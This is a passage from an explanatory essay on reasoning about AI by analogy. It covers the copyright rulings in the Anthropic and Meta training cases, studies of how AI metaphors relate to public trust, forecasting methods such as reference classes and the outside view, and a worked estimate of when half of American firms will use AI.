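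The authors also argued that AI would produce an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed that it would, but replied that their complaint was no different from one about "training schoolchildren to write well". In his view, copyright law does not exist to protect authors from competition.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy" in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A child who learns to write will produce a few works at most, but one person with an AI model can quickly produce countless works. Chhabria feared that these would dilute the market. A famous biography of Lyndon Johnson might still sell, but lesser-known ones might not,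 and fewer people would then write them. Legal Newsline quotes him saying that no other use of copyrighted works has "anything near the potential to flood the market".

A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Suppose that one in every thousand pupils becomes an author and writes 20 books over 40 years. Teaching a million pupils then adds about 500 books a year. If a million people each ask an AI model for one book a year, they add a million, or 2,000 times as many. (All these numbers are invented, and most of the AI books might find no readers.)

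Alsup had accepted that there might be an explosion of competing works, so the judges' disagreement was about the law. If copyright law ignores competition from works that don't copy the originals, the number of such works makes no difference, and the comparison with schoolchildren holds. If the law aims to preserve people's reasons to write, the number may be decisive. Judges had little need to settle this question while people wrote all the books, because teaching children to write never threatened to ruin the market.

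The comparison is stronger on the purpose of training than on its effect on the market. Both judges thought training was a highly "transformative" use of the books, meaning it served a new purpose. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the comparison with schoolchildren absurd, partly because AI can memorise books and reproduce them. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the books, but the authors suing the company hadn't claimed that Claude gave users illegal copies.

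Despite their disagreement, both judges ruled for the companies on training. Chhabria said he had no choice, because the authors presented no evidence that Llama would dilute the market for their books. He stressed that his ruling applied only to these thirteen authors and didn't make Meta's training lawful in general. Authors who bring better evidence of market dilution might therefore win before Chhabria but lose before Alsup.

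Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. His comparison with human readers supports this ruling too, since a student who is free to learn from a book still can't steal it. When Anthropic asked him to put the case on hold, Alsup (2025) refused and quoted a concession by the company's own lawyer: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". The following month Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. After the settlement, neither side had much reason to ask a higher court to review Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren.

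The case against Meta was still going on a year after Chhabria's ruling. The authors suing the company wanted to appeal a partial summary judgment order before the rest of the case ended. Meta's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Partial Summary Judgment Order* (2026), filed on 22 June, asked the court not to allow it.

### Do comparisons change people's minds?

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent), while only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

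The researchers used a language model to test whether each comparison made AI sound human. For "AI is a teacher", they checked whether "he" or "she" was a more likely replacement for "AI" than "it". The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34 percent over the period. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, sex, race, survey date and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of comparisons explained another 3 percent, and adding scores for how human, warm and competent each comparison made AI sound explained 6 percent more.

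These scores are rough. For example, the program rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm descriptions of AI. The data also can't show whether a comparison affects trust, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. People may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it. People also gave their comparisons before answering the survey's questions about trust, which could have influenced their answers.

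*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which people planned a trip with an assistant after reading one of four descriptions of it, or no description. The assistant was secretly a person in every case, so its real ability didn't depend on the description. People rated it more highly after a description that made it sound less competent, probably because it then exceeded their expectations. A comparison can therefore change how people judge a system they have used themselves, but the experiment doesn't show that it would change their views on how to regulate AI.

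Research on crime offers some evidence that metaphors can affect policy preferences. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than those who read about it as a "beast". Later attempts to replicate this effect have had mixed results.

Legal scholars often assume that comparisons strongly influence AI law. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). He argues that the choice between terms such as "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology" could determine what AI policy looks like, as The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains.

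*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that governments have fallen into an "analogy trap". The European Union's AI Act, for example, borrows heavily from product safety laws, which focus on checking a product before it goes on sale. This approach works less well for a general-purpose AI model than for a toaster, because the model's makers can't foresee everything that people will use it for.

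This is a reasonable criticism of the law, but it doesn't show that comparing AI to products caused the problem. The European Union already had product-safety rules and people who knew how to enforce them, so lawmakers might have reused them whatever they thought AI resembled. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that policymakers often reason successfully from existing frameworks. They propose treating some AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, companies and the state, which would mean comparing them to institutions instead of products.

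## How should one reason about a technology that may be new in kind?

Even Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' proposal for a new kind of actor relies on comparisons. Dijkstra would have advised against making comparisons at all. Others try to compare more carefully, collect statistics on many past cases, or work out what a technology will do from how it works. Some of these methods have much better evidence behind them than others.

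### Starting afresh

Dijkstra's advice to approach a radical novelty with a blank mind makes some sense for programming, because a student who knows a programming language's definitions can prove things about a program without comparing it to anything familiar. A forecaster has no such definitions to work from, and everything she knows about how fast firms adopt new machines comes from earlier machines.

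Suppose that a forecaster with a truly blank mind has to guess how long it will take for half of American firms to use AI, and knows only that it will take between one and 100 years. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than ten years is about 9 percent. If every doubling of the time is equally likely, so that one to two years is as probable as 50 to 100, the chance is 50 percent. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either assumption without finding out how long such adoption usually takes.

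A weaker version of the advice is more useful. Schwartz, the New York lawyer, needed only to drop the comparison with a search engine, not to forget everything he knew about legal research. Writing down one's own ideas before looking for an analogy may also help, since Gick and Holyoak's students hardly ever thought of protecting the healthy tissue once they had read about the fortress.

### Several cases instead of one

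People who use analogies often stop at the first one that supports what they already expect. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

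In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure meant to prevent this. Experts read a description of a situation, list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and note which outcome it points to. An administrator then uses the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar as the forecast. Green and Armstrong gave this step to an administrator because they thought experts know useful things but are bad at combining them.

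The test used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, experts picked the outcome from a list of three to six possible outcomes. Random guesses would have been right 28 percent of the time. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32 percent of the time, and those who used structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time.

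In Green and Armstrong's 2004 draft, analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Forecasts using analogies were right 92 percent of the time about the dam, compared with 50 percent for unaided judgement, but 57 percent of the time about the nurses' dispute, compared with 73. If the method made no difference, each of the eight gaps would be equally likely to favour either side. The gaps would then add up to a total at least this favourable to analogies in 11 of the 256 possible combinations, or about 4 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence, but not overwhelming, especially as the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random.

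Experts with more years in conflict management did no better than those with fewer. Experts who could name two or more similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one did better and were right 60 percent of the time, though this figure rests on only 23 forecasts. Experts overruled their own analogies 22 times and were right in 25 percent of them, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45 percent.

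The method is weaker for a technology that is new in kind, because experts may not be able to think of any analogies. Another 44 forecasts came from experts who were supposed to use analogies but couldn't think of any, and only 34 percent of these were right. Conflicts are also easier to forecast by analogy in one respect, because people probably bargain today for much the same reasons as decades ago.

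### Forecasting sales

A test with consumer electronics comes closer to the problem of new technology. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, used the Bass model, a standard description of how a product spreads:

new buyers per year = (p + q · Y / m) · (m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have already bought the product, and m is the number who eventually will. The constant p measures how readily people buy it on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly they copy others. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, half of the eventual buyers will have bought it after about 7.4 years. If q is 0.8 instead, it takes about 4.6 years.

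Forecasters have no sales figures from which to estimate p and q for a product that isn't on sale yet, so they borrow the values from older products. Goodwin and colleagues used 23 products from before 1995, such as fax machines and video recorders, to forecast American sales of 21 later ones, such as DVD players and smartphones. They measured the average error as a percentage of a product's average annual sales.

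| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 14 percent |
| The best single older product, known only afterwards | 30 percent |
| The average of all 23 older products | 53 percent |
| The average of the five most similar products | 53 percent |
| The single most similar product | 65 percent |
| One older product chosen at random | 69 percent |
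| Averages from two published collections | 69 and 103 percent |

The researchers judged similarity by 13 features, including whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner had to work to afford it. Even so, the most similar product was not significantly better than a random one. Averaging several products helped, and five or six gave most of the benefit.

Real forecasts would probably be worse than these, because Goodwin and colleagues assumed that the forecaster already knew m. The errors were large partly because q was much higher for the later products. People may have copied each other faster because of the internet, or prices may have fallen more quickly. Averaging can cancel out the peculiarities of individual products, but not an error that all the older products share. A forecaster in 1995 who used only older products could not have foreseen this change.

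### The record of past projects

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a small team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague who knew the field well how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He thought this team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the episode in a 1993 paper, and Green and Armstrong retell it.

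Kahneman and Lovallo called an estimate based on a project's details the inside view. The outside view ignores most of those details and uses the record of a reference class, a group of similar past cases.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, turned this idea into a procedure for builders. He and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that railways cost on average 45 percent more than planned. A planner who uses his method looks up how far similar projects overran and adds enough to cover the risk:

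budget = estimate · (1 + overrun)

In 2004, consultants applied this method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh whose basic cost estimate was £255 million. Half of the past rail projects had overrun by more than 40 percent, and a fifth by more than 57 percent. The city therefore needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Its planners had allowed £320 million.

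A reference class has more cases than an ordinary analogy, and they should resemble the new case more closely. This appears to help. *The outside view*, a guide to business decisions, reports a 2012 finding by Lovallo and colleagues that the outside view worked better for private equity investments than a few familiar analogies did. But people rarely assemble a reference class. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue.

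A reference class can sometimes help even with a radically new machine. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, which makes images of slices through the body. EMI took about five years to release one, and competitors with similar X-ray technology and better sales networks then overtook it. McKinsey Quarterly argues, with the benefit of hindsight, that a reference class would have helped EMI plan better. Although the scanner was new, many companies had already faced EMI's commercial problem of selling an invention without an established sales network.

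### The argument about the outside view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, accepts the outside view for everyday projects. For example, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) compares predicting such projects to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

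Yudkowsky thinks there is no such barrel of similar past cases for AI that improves itself. A fellow blogger had compared it to prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have compared it to the origin of life, and concluded that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. He calls trading rival comparisons like these "reference class tennis". People will be able to say afterwards which class was right, but that doesn't help them choose one now.

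Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this in a 2005 email discussion called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that people tend to choose an analogy after they have decided what the answer should be. Hanson (2005) answered that one can do statistics on any set of cases. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the result when he chose that set of cases. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

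Some evidence supports Hanson, since Green and Armstrong's simple rule did better than the experts' own conclusions. But those experts were judging familiar kinds of conflict, and Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that the method works there. His objection is strongest where the choice of reference class matters more than the data in it. For self-improving AI, the forecast ranges from "never" to an economy that doubles in weeks, depending on the class, and statistics on farming can't settle whether farming is the right comparison. *The Outside View isn't magic* adds that Hanson's growth series may fit a pattern partly because of how he selected the points.

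Neither man's method has an impressive record on AI. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that, from an outside view, the AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. Unlike those earlier booms, this one has brought AI into a fifth of American firms. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and make "weak, vague predictions", which are harder to refute mainly because they have no dates.

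In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, Hanson denied that he wanted to cut off discussion and agreed that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the terms have become too vague to be useful. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists at least eight things people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. The other uses gain credibility from experiments that tested something else.

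Kokotajlo quotes a claim that people must use the outside view to understand a takeoff of artificial general intelligence because nobody has ever seen one. He answers that this is exactly backwards, since the method would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He recommends naming the actual method instead of saying "the outside view". One reviewer objected that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that the distinction had often helped him. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) makes the milder proposal of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" and using several reference classes. This fits the sales forecasts, where averages of several products did better than any single choice.

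### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

Some decisions leave no time to collect a reference class. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught American officials a quicker method and described it in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. An official first writes down what is known, what is unclear and what people are presuming. She then lists the similarities and differences between the present case and any past case that comes to mind.

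One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that seemed related to the one of 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. The two cases were alike in the type of virus and its spread from person to person. An important difference was that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu. Nobody knew whether the virus would spread beyond the camp or how severe it would be. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but no epidemic came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

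Before the campaign began, a public-health expert named Russell Alexander asked which new facts would make his colleagues change their minds about vaccinating everyone, but they did not pursue the question. Neustadt and May recommend asking the same question about every important presumption.

Hesse had already sorted analogies into likenesses, differences and unknowns, but Alexander's question adds a way to notice when a comparison no longer holds. The method takes very little effort, though there is no good measure of how much it improves decisions. Green and Armstrong searched for earlier tests of structured analogies and found none.

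### Reasoning from mechanism

In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky (2008) invents a debate in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. More analogies won't settle this, but knowing what happens inside a living body might.

Engineers reason this way when they build something for the first time. Before the first moon landing, they had no statistics on earlier landings, so they calculated how thousands of parts would behave together. Yudkowsky's Plato points out that they still assumed each screw would behave as screws had before. He is right, and the method can work for a machine that is new in kind because engineers apply past experience to its familiar parts rather than to the whole.

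Szilard reasoned in much the same way about neutrons and the chain reaction. But the theorists who set too low a limit for superconductors also reasoned from a mechanism. Yudkowsky admits that people may have no good way to predict the whole when they understand its parts poorly.

Knowing the mechanism also helps more in predicting whether something can happen than when it will. Szilard could not have calculated in 1933 that chemists would split uranium five years later. Hanson suspected that people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that leads to an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. It therefore makes sense to use the mechanism to judge what a new technology can do and the historical record to estimate how fast people will take it up.

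### When will half of American firms use AI?

About 22 percent of American firms used AI in July 2026, according to the Census Bureau. The bureau's historical figures show how long electricity, personal computers and the internet each took to go from 22 to 50 percent of homes. These figures count homes rather than firms, but they cover all three technologies in a similar way. The dates below are estimates made by drawing straight lines between survey results.

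| Source case | From 22 to 50 percent of homes | Half of firms would use AI by | Relation it relies on | Drop it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1915 to 1924, about 9 years | 2035 | People can't start until someone builds a network and wires the building | Firms can use AI with the equipment they already have |
| Personal computers | 1993 to 2000, about 7 years | 2033 | People wait until an expensive machine becomes cheap and easy enough | AI gets much cheaper and easier, but adoption doesn't speed up |
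| The internet | 1998 to 2001, about 3 years | 2029 | It runs on equipment many people already own and gets more useful as others join | Adoption doesn't speed up as more firms join |

The three dates are six years apart, but counting from the launch of each technology would put them much further apart. Half of American homes had electricity about 42 years after Edison's first power station, a computer 23 years after the first mass-market models, and the internet ten years after the web became public. Adding those intervals to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would give roughly 2065, 2046 and 2033. This method is worse because it ignores how quickly AI has already reached 22 percent.

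The condition for dropping the analogy to electricity is largely met, since a firm can use a chatbot through its existing computers and internet connection. Electricity may still be the best comparison for other questions, such as when firms will reorganise enough to gain much from AI.

The survey can help choose between the other two. If AI follows the path of personal computers, about 25 percent of firms will use it in July 2027, and if it follows the path of the internet, about 30 percent will. A result close to either figure would be a good reason to drop the other comparison.

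We can also extend the recent trend without any analogy. The share rose from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months, or six points a year. At that pace it will reach 50 percent in early 2031. An S-shaped curve is more realistic, because adoption usually speeds up before it slows down. On such a curve the quantity

ln(P / (L − P))

rises at a steady rate, where P is the share of firms that use AI and L is the highest share that ever will. If L is 100 percent, half of firms will use AI by about November 2029. If L is 60 percent, because many small firms never find a use for it, the date moves to the spring of 2031. If L is below 50 percent, it never happens. Rounding matters too. The true rise could have been anything from three to five points, which with L at 100 percent would put the date anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031.

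The sales research suggests averaging the dates for personal computers and the internet, which gives a reasonable forecast of about 2031. A plausible range is 2029 to 2035, and there is some chance that the share levels off below half. This forecast rests on very few cases, and the electronics forecasts were often badly wrong even though they drew on more cases.

All three comparisons also depend on someone at each firm deciding to start using the technology. That may change. If software companies build AI into the email and accounting programs that firms already have, millions of firms could begin using it through a routine update. The three comparisons would then no longer apply, and it would be more useful to find out how many firms use those programs.
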